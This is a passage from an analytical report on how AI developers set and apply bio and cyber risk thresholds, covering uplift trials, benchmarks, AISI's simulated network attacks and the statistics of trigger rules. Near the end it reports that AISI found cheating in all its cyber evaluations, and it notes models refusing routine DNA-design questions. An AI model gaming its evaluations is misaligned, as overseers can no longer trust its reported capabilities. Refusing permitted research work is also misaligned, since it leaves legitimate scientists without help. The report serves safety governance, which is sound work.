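| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" assistance | "Uplift" in reference scenarios |
| What the help leads to | They make or obtain weapons and deploy them | They create known threats | More expected harm, at severe scale |
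| Compared with | No baseline in the definition | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

Google's threshold depends on an attacker's resources, while CB-1 and High depend on the attacker's skill. A trained virologist with little money is therefore relevant to Google's threshold, but not obviously to the other two.

Most uplift trials also use a different baseline from OpenAI's. Their comparison groups use today's internet, including AI answers, while OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. If both groups in a trial do equally well, both may still be doing better than novices could have done in 2021, and the trial wouldn't show it.

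None of the three definitions gives a number for the amount of help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If 100,000 people with the right background tried to make a weapon, 0.01 per cent would be ten people. That would be alarming, but no trial of a realistic size could detect so small an effect.

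Google's wording accounts for rare successes better, in principle, because expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, even though hardly anyone who uses the model can make a weapon. But no laboratory test measures the chance of an attack, so someone has to estimate it.

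### How each developer gets from scores to a decision

Anthropic describes the principle behind its 2023 policy as "if-then": if a model exceeded a certain capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. The policy also required Anthropic to specify the tests in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced this requirement with one for an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious compared with the real threshold of concern, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

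The 2024 rule required Anthropic to show that the model had not crossed the threshold. If the results were inconclusive, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it.

The current policy is a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026 and has had several revisions since. Anthropic now says it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold. This is a different standard of proof, because a developer may sincerely believe that a model hasn't crossed a threshold without being able to show that the model is far from it. Anthropic acknowledges the problem that, with this flexibility, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

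OpenAI still sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a risk level. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the scores are below the thresholds, the group may conclude, without further investigation, that the model hasn't reached the High level. If they are above, it can decide that the model has reached that level or ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. Its conclusion reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards.

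In practice, OpenAI therefore uses a set of triggers, and experts then make an overall judgement. Low scores can end the process early, while high scores usually lead to more work. This fits the earlier point that failing an easy test is stronger evidence than passing it.

Google sets alert thresholds below its critical level, so that an alert should come before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches a threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. But if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

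Moving an alert threshold after a model has reached it looks suspicious, but a developer can have a good reason to do so. If the test is too easy, every later model will reach the same threshold and nobody will learn anything from it. Outsiders would need to see the evidence for the move to judge whether it was justified. Google admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Google DeepMind (2025) calls them "holistic", much as OpenAI does.

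An outsider therefore can't predict any of these decisions from the scores. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. They scored earlier versions of the policies, but the current versions still rely on the same sort of words.

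### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4, including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. It called this decision "precautionary and provisional" and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It didn't claim to have found the dangerous capability, and its 2024 rule didn't require it to do so before applying the protections.

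*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the evidence. Anthropic had reported ten biological tests for Opus 4 and given concrete risk thresholds for them. One was an uplift trial in which people planned, on paper, how to acquire a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic had decided that five times that score would mean "significant additional risk".

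A fivefold uplift from a baseline of 25 per cent would require a score of 125 per cent. Ho and Berg found this confusing because Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. If scores stop at 100 per cent, the largest possible uplift from that baseline is fourfold, so even a perfect assistant would miss the threshold, and the threshold couldn't be used to rule the capability in. A developer can avoid this by setting the threshold as a difference in percentage points, or by checking the highest possible ratio once it knows the baseline.

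On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to do this by defeating the filters than by stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but the revision also made ASL-3 easier to adopt just before Anthropic adopted it. The policy's record of changes doesn't show whether the coming release influenced the revision.

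OpenAI had sounded much more confident a month earlier. It wrote in its framework of 15 April 2025 that even without safeguards, its most advanced models "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas such as biology. Ho and Berg write that o4-mini, an OpenAI model from that spring, was broadly as capable as Opus 4.

The burden of proof is the best-documented reason for the difference. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was far from the threshold, whereas OpenAI only had to judge whether its models had reached one. The threshold wording probably mattered less, since both companies' thresholds concerned people with basic technical training. Opus 4 might also have been better at biology, or Anthropic might have drawn out more of its model's ability. Each company ran its private tests only on its own models, so the published documents don't show how much each factor contributed.

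Three months after that confident statement, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High. It presented this as a precaution too, not as proof that the agent could help a novice make a weapon. The agent could use tools in ways an ordinary chatbot couldn't, and OpenAI's biological tests cover tool use as well as advice, so part of the change may reflect a real increase in capability. OpenAI may also have become less willing to tolerate doubt, or may have had its safeguards ready. Its framework allows it to start building safeguards before it has decided that a model is High, and having them ready makes that decision easier. Readers can't tell from the framework which explanation is right.

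### What an alert means for Gemini

Google's best-known alert shows how its system works, though it concerned cyberattacks rather than biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the "early warning alert threshold" for helping with serious cyberattacks, according to its model card, quoted in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. It sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place, but didn't declare that the model had reached that level.

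The rules for a biological alert are the same. This means that the three developers can give very different labels to one inconclusive dossier.

| Developer | If the tests neither show the capability nor exclude it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, under its 2024 rule | It applies the stronger safeguards, because it can't show that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| OpenAI | Its advisory group may treat the threshold as crossed or not crossed, or ask for more tests |
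| Google DeepMind | If the model has reached an alert threshold, the company checks how close it is to the critical level and plans a response |

The labels alone therefore don't show which model is more dangerous or determine which safeguards a developer must use. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker protections. OpenAI can lower its requirements for a similar reason, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other company and finds that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully increase.

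### Known weapons but not novel ones

In its 2026 model reports, Anthropic has gone beyond precaution on known weapons but found that its models haven't crossed the threshold for novel ones. It considered CB-1 "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's threat models, partly because the model can give specific, actionable information that saves even experts a lot of time. This evidence is slightly indirect in GRADE's sense, because CB-1 is about people with basic training, not experts. Still, a model that saves experts time would very likely help other people too.

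The finding on CB-2 is harder to follow over time because Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording is about replacing the expertise of world-leading specialists. It says Anthropic describes the revision as a clarification, not a change of substance.

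Some models would get a different result, though. Suppose a model helps a capable team work twice as fast on a novel agent, but the team still needs a leading specialist for the hardest step. That model doesn't cross the new threshold, although it arguably crosses the old one. The new wording specifies more precisely what the model must be able to do, which should make graders more consistent. But it is also harder to test, because a proper human baseline would have to come from the few hundred people in the world whom the model might replace.

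The actions each conclusion would require probably matter as well. Anthropic already had its ASL-3 protections when it judged that a model had likely crossed CB-1, and it plans to maintain or improve them for such models. For a model that crosses CB-2, it would have to extend those protections to more uses and identify for policymakers the most worrying routes to a weapon. It also recommends that the whole industry use much stronger security at that level, though it doesn't promise to do so alone. A company is likely to find it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards are already in place, though this doesn't prove that the difference influenced Anthropic's finding.

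### When developers use the same test

Shared tests should make these comparisons easier. A well-known one is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot complicated virology experiments, often using images as well as text. The questions cover practical know-how that a model shouldn't be able to find online. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialties.

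Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than the other two public benchmarks that developers used most. LAB-Bench tests general skills for biology research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists mostly of textbook-style questions about hazardous knowledge. By June 2025 leading models were close to the maximum score on both. They had also outscored the experts on the VCT, but still had plenty of room to improve on it.

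Because experts score low on the VCT, a model's result can easily be interpreted in two ways. A model that scored 40 per cent would have done almost twice as well as specialists in their own field, so the result could not rule out expert-level troubleshooting knowledge. It would also have got most of the questions wrong, and a novice who followed its advice might not notice the mistakes. A developer that compares models with experts could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that asks whether a novice could rely on the answers.

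Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported results on tasks from a newer test, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). Its three tasks for AI agents measure whether a model can design DNA fragments, evade DNA order screening, and program a laboratory robot. *ABC-Bench* compares eight models with biologists who had a relevant PhD or similar experience and were given up to five hours for each task.

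| Skill tested | Experts' mean score (maximum 1) | Published results for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 | Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score, but refused more than half the time |
| Getting round order screening | 0.22 | The agents' weakest task; Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores |

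Liu and colleagues report that all the agents beat the median expert on all three tasks. That can't include the three models that refused every question on the screening task, because they have no score there. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely refused and got a score, so comparing it with the other companies' models on that task would show more about their refusals than about their knowledge.

OpenAI avoids this problem in its own assessments by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons. Outsiders usually don't have such a version, so for the most sensitive questions, the developer may be the only one that can measure what its model can do. Outsiders can compare two developers' scores only if both developers used similar tools and removed refusals equally well.

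Liu and colleagues also tested an older OpenAI model on the robot task in a real laboratory. A person passed on any error messages, the model corrected its program, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The model did better than it had in simulation, where it hadn't always checked its own work. The benchmark underestimated the model's practical skill, although people often worry about benchmarks exaggerating it, so a developer that had used the simulated score to rule out the skill would have been wrong.

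### Novices in a real laboratory

None of these tests shows whether a model helps a beginner do laboratory work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tried to find out with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Their task, which was harmless and took about three days, was to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

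Three of the five participants with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about half the time, as in the earlier made-up trial of ten friends, which had the same numbers. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. Experts also gave participants some help when they were stuck, so the success rates are hard to apply to people working alone.

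The researchers did learn from watching volunteers use the models. In preparatory work, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 version didn't seem to have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues would like future studies to focus more on how AI helps people and where they get stuck, and less on statistical significance. That would help developers choose better benchmarks, but a developer whose threshold depends on "significant" or "meaningful" help also needs to know how large the uplift is.

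The laboratory trial that Musheno cites, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, was much larger, with 153 novices. They randomly assigned participants to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with the model making novices much less successful or nearly tripling their success rate.

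Hong and colleagues also made a post-hoc estimate, meaning one they hadn't planned before they saw the data. It combines results from the separate tasks, so it also uses data from people who never finished the sequence. It suggests that novices with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A developer that acts only once uplift has been shown can say that the trial didn't show any. The main result was slightly in the opposite direction, and both intervals include 1. The developer can add that the 1.4 came from an unplanned analysis, and that researchers who try enough analyses will often find one that suggests uplift by chance.

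A developer that thinks uplift must be ruled out can use the same trial to argue the opposite. The interval for the post-hoc estimate reaches 2.62, and most of it is above 1. If the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly an 85 per cent chance that the models helped at least a little, and a 13 per cent chance that they at least doubled success. Even if AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference at most about a quarter of the time.

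Both developers would be describing the trial correctly. To settle their disagreement, they would first have to agree on how much uplift matters. Suppose they chose a doubling. If the model in fact made no difference and the completion rate was 6 per cent, a trial would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a doubling. That is more than six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

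An easier task would produce more successes and need fewer people, but it could hide uplift in another way. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their own task was too easy because people without AI could mostly complete it, and they recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI. Such a task can clearly reveal a large uplift, but it is poor at ruling out a moderate one because almost everyone fails with or without AI.

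### Epoch AI's criticism

Ho and Berg looked at eight developers and concluded that their tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's, and most of the public benchmarks had become too easy for leading models. No biological test had an agreed score that all developers could use as a trigger.

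Ho and Berg also found that developers gave too little detail about most of their other tests for outsiders to judge what the tests measured. Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed scoring guide for a weapons test could help an attacker. But developers often left out harmless facts too, such as the range of possible scores or who had done the red-teaming. Reporting standards such as STREAM would require them to include these facts. Because developers have a reason to keep scores low, Ho and Berg would trust tests by outsiders more. In June 2025 they could find no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

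Written tests like these also can't settle two of the objections from Righetti's sceptic: that a novice may lack the physical skill for laboratory work, and that an attacker wouldn't have a proper laboratory.

Ho and Berg think both objections are partly right. They reply that expert virologists don't seem to treat physical skill as much more important than other barriers, and that some practical know-how can be put into words. The VCT is meant to measure that kind. Many people also have access to a laboratory already. The objections therefore give reason to doubt that a high score means danger, but they don't show that a high-scoring model is safe.

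For that reason, Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying its ASL-3 protections. This is consistent with their criticism, because the tests were too weak either to show that Opus 4 was dangerous or to rule that out.

### The case for precautionary classification

The argument for acting on weak evidence depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, safeguards are worth having when:

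p × (harm that the safeguards would prevent) > (cost of the safeguards)

If the capability, when real, would cause harm 20 times the cost of the safeguards, a developer should apply them whenever p is above 5 per cent. In the earlier quiz example, a grader who started at 50 per cent was still at 11 per cent after the model failed, so the developer should apply the safeguards despite that result.

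Adding safeguards when test results are inconclusive also gives developers a better reason to test well. A developer that wants fewer safeguards must then pay for tests good enough to show that the model is safe, whereas it could save money by testing badly if inconclusive results led to no new safeguards.

Safeguards can also hinder legitimate research. Designing DNA fragments is a routine part of biological research, yet several Claude models refused more than half of Liu and colleagues' questions about it. A scientist with a legitimate question would probably find this annoying and might switch to a model with fewer safeguards. The calculation above also depends on a probability and a harm that nobody knows at all precisely. If the possible harm is a pandemic, the formula can justify almost any safeguard for almost any capable model.

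A developer that sets a precautionary level also needs a way to lower it. Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 provisional, but reversing it would have required a convincing rule-out result, and models were improving on every test that might have provided one. The company later judged that a stronger model had likely crossed the same threshold. This suggests that Anthropic was right to prepare early, though it doesn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

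Newman and colleagues recommend building a safety margin into the threshold and involving people outside the companies in setting it. A developer could then say that a model had crossed a deliberately low threshold without suggesting that the model was known to be dangerous. Google's alert thresholds are close to this, but Google sets them itself and can change them.

Precaution gets harder to justify as the required response becomes more demanding. OpenAI's High level mainly requires strong safeguards before a model is released, while its Critical level requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had to consider the Critical level for cybersecurity in August 2026, when it announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model.

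## Cyberattacks: one shared test and a proposed common trigger

Developers are easier to compare in cybersecurity than in biology, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has given several companies' models the same long test. In it, models try to take over The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built. Models began to succeed in April 2026. In July, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposed that every developer should strengthen its safeguards once one of its models can complete the test.

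### What The Last Ones measures

The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model has to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it can copy sensitive data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

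Capture-the-flag exercises mostly test these skills one at a time. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level exercises, but a long attack can fail at any step. A model that completed each step 97 per cent of the time and could not retry would complete all 32 steps only about 38 per cent of the time.

The Last Ones is an easier target than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and it isn't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once it is inside their networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A GRADE rater would mark the test down for indirectness if a developer used it as evidence that the model could attack well-defended companies.

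Results also depend on the limit set on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This limit works as a computing budget. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59 per cent when AISI raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes at one limit might therefore finish at a higher one.

### Completed runs, and why the counts differ

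The table combines AISI's published figures with those that Anterola and colleagues collected.

| Model | Completed runs | Runs and token limits | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 10 runs to 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 15 runs to 10 million, 5 to 100 million | 11 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 | 10 runs to 10 million, 5 to 100 million | About 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 10 runs to 100 million | 16 |
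| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 | 10 runs to 100 million | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 | 10 runs to 100 million | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 10 runs to 100 million | Unclear |

Mythos Preview has two counts because AISI tested two versions, or checkpoints, of it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute got access to the newer one after its first tests. Anterola and colleagues list an average of 22 steps beside the newer version's six completions. That average probably belongs to the earlier version, because AISI had published it with that version's three completions.

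The two counts for GPT-5.5 are harder to explain. Anterola and colleagues take 2 of 10 from OpenAI's report on the model, while AISI gives 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the model in AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so AISI may have tested a different version, but nobody has confirmed this.

Luck alone could plausibly explain either difference. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, and nine of the 20 runs would have succeeded with either one, dividing the runs at random would still produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also solved a second AISI network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model, including the earlier version, had ever solved it.

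A model's name therefore isn't enough to identify which version AISI tested. A developer could truthfully report an early checkpoint's score and release a more capable version under the same name a few weeks later.

### A harder network

Openly downloadable models have been catching up with closed ones. In July 2026, AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this finding didn't predict whether later open models would match the large gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

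In December 2026, AISI published results for a much harder network called Zero Energy. It imitates a company doing sensitive research and has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders deliberately left no route through it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

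The models had an objective and no further instructions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

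AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or a human partner could improve them. But the test may also have been too easy. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

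How much "every completed run" shows also depends on the number of runs. If a model succeeded in 3 out of 3, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 29 per cent. After 10 out of 10, the lower limit would be 69 per cent. An evaluator also has to decide how to count runs that crashed, since leaving them out inflates the success rate of a model that tends to crash when stuck.

### What the developers' policies made of such results

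The companies' cyber thresholds refer to different things, as the wording collected by Anterola and colleagues shows.

| Developer and level | What the level requires |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It may do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
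| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems. Alternatively, it devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, policy of February 2026 | No cyber threshold |

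OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anterola and colleagues see this as a threshold working as intended, and think the test results clearly crossed it. Results from The Last Ones can't establish that the model crossed the threshold on their own, because a small network with no defenders is hardly a "reasonably hardened" target. OpenAI would need other evidence, perhaps about the model's ability to find and exploit flaws.

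Zero Energy comes much closer to the second route to Critical because, given a single objective, the two Astra models worked out new techniques against a hardened network. Someone could still argue that a network without defenders isn't fully hardened, or that success on one network doesn't show a general ability. Either way, the December results make OpenAI's caution in August about the Critical level look sensible.

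Google's threshold again depends on expected harm, which completed runs alone can't measure. OpenAI could therefore rate a model High even if it doesn't reach Google's threshold. Anterola and colleagues quote the September 2025 version of Google's framework, which Google updated in April 2026.

Anthropic used to list major cyberattacks as a possible danger but wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in February 2026 without having set a threshold. It has revised its policy several times since, but Anterola and colleagues still found no cyber threshold in July. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but Anthropic's policy did not require any response to that result.

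Anthropic responded anyway. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. A company can take a danger seriously without a threshold, but outsiders then can't know in advance what it will do next time or hold it to a commitment.

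### Expected harm as a common unit

To compare these policies, Anterola and colleagues convert capabilities into expected harm. For each kind of attack:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from ordinary phishing to national-scale sabotage. Ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, account for $100 billion (50,000 attempts × 0.5 × $4 million).

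Then they estimate what a model like Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. They assume 5,000 more ransomware attempts, an increase of 10 per cent, and take the success rate of 0.6 directly from the 6 completed runs out of 10. The extra harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

This calculation counts only the new attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing attempts from 0.5 to 0.6, the extra harm would be $32 billion. The 0.6 success rate could also be far too high for companies with real defenders. Anterola and colleagues get 0.084, about a seventh as much, when they instead multiply borrowed expert estimates for each stage of an attack. They describe the gap as an unresolved problem.

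For all ten kinds of attack together, they estimate $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. Most of this doesn't depend on the test they use, because it comes from phishing, scams and simple malware. Any reasonably helpful chatbot might assist with those, whether or not it could take over a network. The total is still $55.9 billion at GPT-5.5's 2 completions out of 10, and $49.9 billion with no completions.

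The comparison figure of $1 billion comes from California and New York laws on catastrophic AI risk. By this measure, even a model that fails every run would be far too dangerous to release publicly. But the laws apply that figure to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year's worth of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their estimate leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. They calculate that even if defenders cancelled out all the extra phishing, scams and other low-skill attacks, about $18 billion of the estimate would remain.

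The method is more useful for showing how much depends on how a company releases a model. To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, a company would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5 per cent of what it would be with public access. It might check customers' identities, watch for misuse and protect the model from theft. Anterola and colleagues estimate that limiting access to trusted customers would achieve this, but they assumed the effectiveness figures, which they call targets for an audit. Nobody has measured whether any real system of safeguards is that effective.

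### Three criteria and a series of triggers

A common trigger needs a common test, and Anterola and colleagues set three criteria for it, taken from an earlier method for modelling AI risk. The test must be unsaturated, meaning that leading models don't already score near the maximum. Other researchers must have validated it by independently repeating it, and what it measures must be relevant to the risk.

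| Test | Unsaturated? | Independently validated? | Relevant to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises | No, about 93 per cent | Yes | Partly |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Repeated by AISI, but not by others | Very |
| BountyBench, which tests one phase of an attack | Yes, at most 5 of 47 tasks | Yes | Moderately |
| CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws | Yes, about 20 per cent | Partly | Very |

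They choose The Last Ones as the main indicator, although it doesn't fully meet their second criterion and may not meet the first for much longer. The newer Mythos Preview already finished more than half its runs, and AISI expects that undefended networks will soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. A saturated test can still serve as a minimum standard, but developers can't use it to determine whether a model far exceeds that standard.

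For that reason the proposal sets triggers at increasing levels of autonomy, from helping with multi-step operations, through finding flaws independently, to carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. The proposal treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately, because a model can improve at one faster than the other. For example, one group's system of AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but that doesn't mean it could take over a company.

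Only the lowest trigger has a precise rule. A developer must apply stronger safeguards when its model's completion rate on The Last Ones is "distinguishable from zero". Testers set the number of runs, the software tools and a limit of 100 million tokens in advance. They then calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a success rate, and the trigger is met if the lower end is above zero. The calculation is meant to prevent a single chance result from deciding the outcome.

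### Why one lucky run still fires the trigger

The calculation doesn't do that. For a 95 per cent interval, the lower end is the success rate at which a model would do as well as it did, or better, only 2.5 per cent of the time. With one success in 10 runs, the lower end L satisfies:

1 − (1 − L)^10 = 0.025

so L is about 0.0025, or a quarter of one per cent. That is tiny, but it is above zero. One success in 1,000 runs would also give a lower end above zero, since a model that truly never succeeds couldn't have succeeded once. The rule is therefore the same as "fire after any success", and the statistics add nothing.

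Whether the trigger fires then depends a lot on luck and on the number of runs. If a model completes the test 5 per cent of the time, the chance that it fires the trigger is 23 per cent in 5 runs, 40 per cent in 10 runs (1 − 0.95^10) and 79 per cent in 30 runs. A developer that tests more carefully is therefore more likely to have to add safeguards, which discourages careful testing unless every developer must use the same number of runs.

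Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no rule because any other cut-off, such as a 5 per cent success rate, would need defending. But choosing the number of runs for their rule also sets a cut-off, without anyone having to explain it. With 10 runs, a model has an even chance of firing the trigger if its true success rate is about 6.7 per cent. With 30 runs, that rate is about 2.3 per cent.

It is just as easy to read too much into failures. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5 per cent for models that completed none of their 10 or 15 runs. After 0 successes in 10 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 31 per cent, so the model's true success rate could be higher than the 20 per cent GPT-5.5 achieved in its 10 runs. Only five of Claude Opus 4.5's runs had the full 100 million tokens. All five failed, which gives an interval extending to 52 per cent. A tester would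 need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 5 per cent.

There is a good argument for setting off the trigger after any success. One completed attack proves that the model can do it, and an attacker can keep trying. At a 5 per cent success rate, 14 independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. On a real network, some of the failures would probably alert the defenders, but an attacker could also try 14 different companies. A regulator convinced by this argument can adopt the any-success rule, say openly that it is a precaution, and fix the number of runs for everyone.

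### A cut-off above zero

To make the trigger depend less on luck, a regulator needs a cut-off above zero and more runs. Suppose it decides that it can tolerate a 5 per cent success rate but not a 20 per cent rate. The trigger could then fire when the lower end of the interval is above 5 per cent.

| Runs | Any-success rule: chance of firing at true rates of 5% and 20% | Successes needed under the new rule | New rule: chance of firing at true rates of 5% and 20% |
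|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% and 89% | 3 | 1% and 32% |
| 30 | 79% and 99.9% | 5 | 2% and 74% |
| 50 | 92% and nearly 100% | 7 | 1% and 90% |

Ten runs are too few for the new rule, because it would miss a model with a 20 per cent success rate about two-thirds of the time. The result for GPT-5.5 would also depend on whether the correct count is 2 or 3 successes out of 10, since the rule is triggered only by 3 or more. Fifty runs work well for both kinds of model.

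With 50 runs, the regulator could also define a result that clears a model. Four or fewer successes would clear it, because the upper end of the interval would be below 20 per cent. Seven or more would fire the trigger. Five or six would be inconclusive, and the developer would have to run more tests or apply the safeguards in the meantime. A model with a true success rate of either 5 or 20 per cent would get an inconclusive result in about 9 per cent of tests.

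Fifty runs on Zero Energy would cost about $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run, or about $21,500 at GPT-6 Astra's $429, whereas a laboratory uplift trial costs millions. AISI has also released a tool that repeats a test until the result is precise enough. This could save money, provided that the stopping rule is fixed before anyone sees the results.

A stricter cut-off takes many more runs to check. The regulator would need nearly 370 runs without a success to show that a success rate was below 1 per cent. People also have to read the run records, because a success may not be genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

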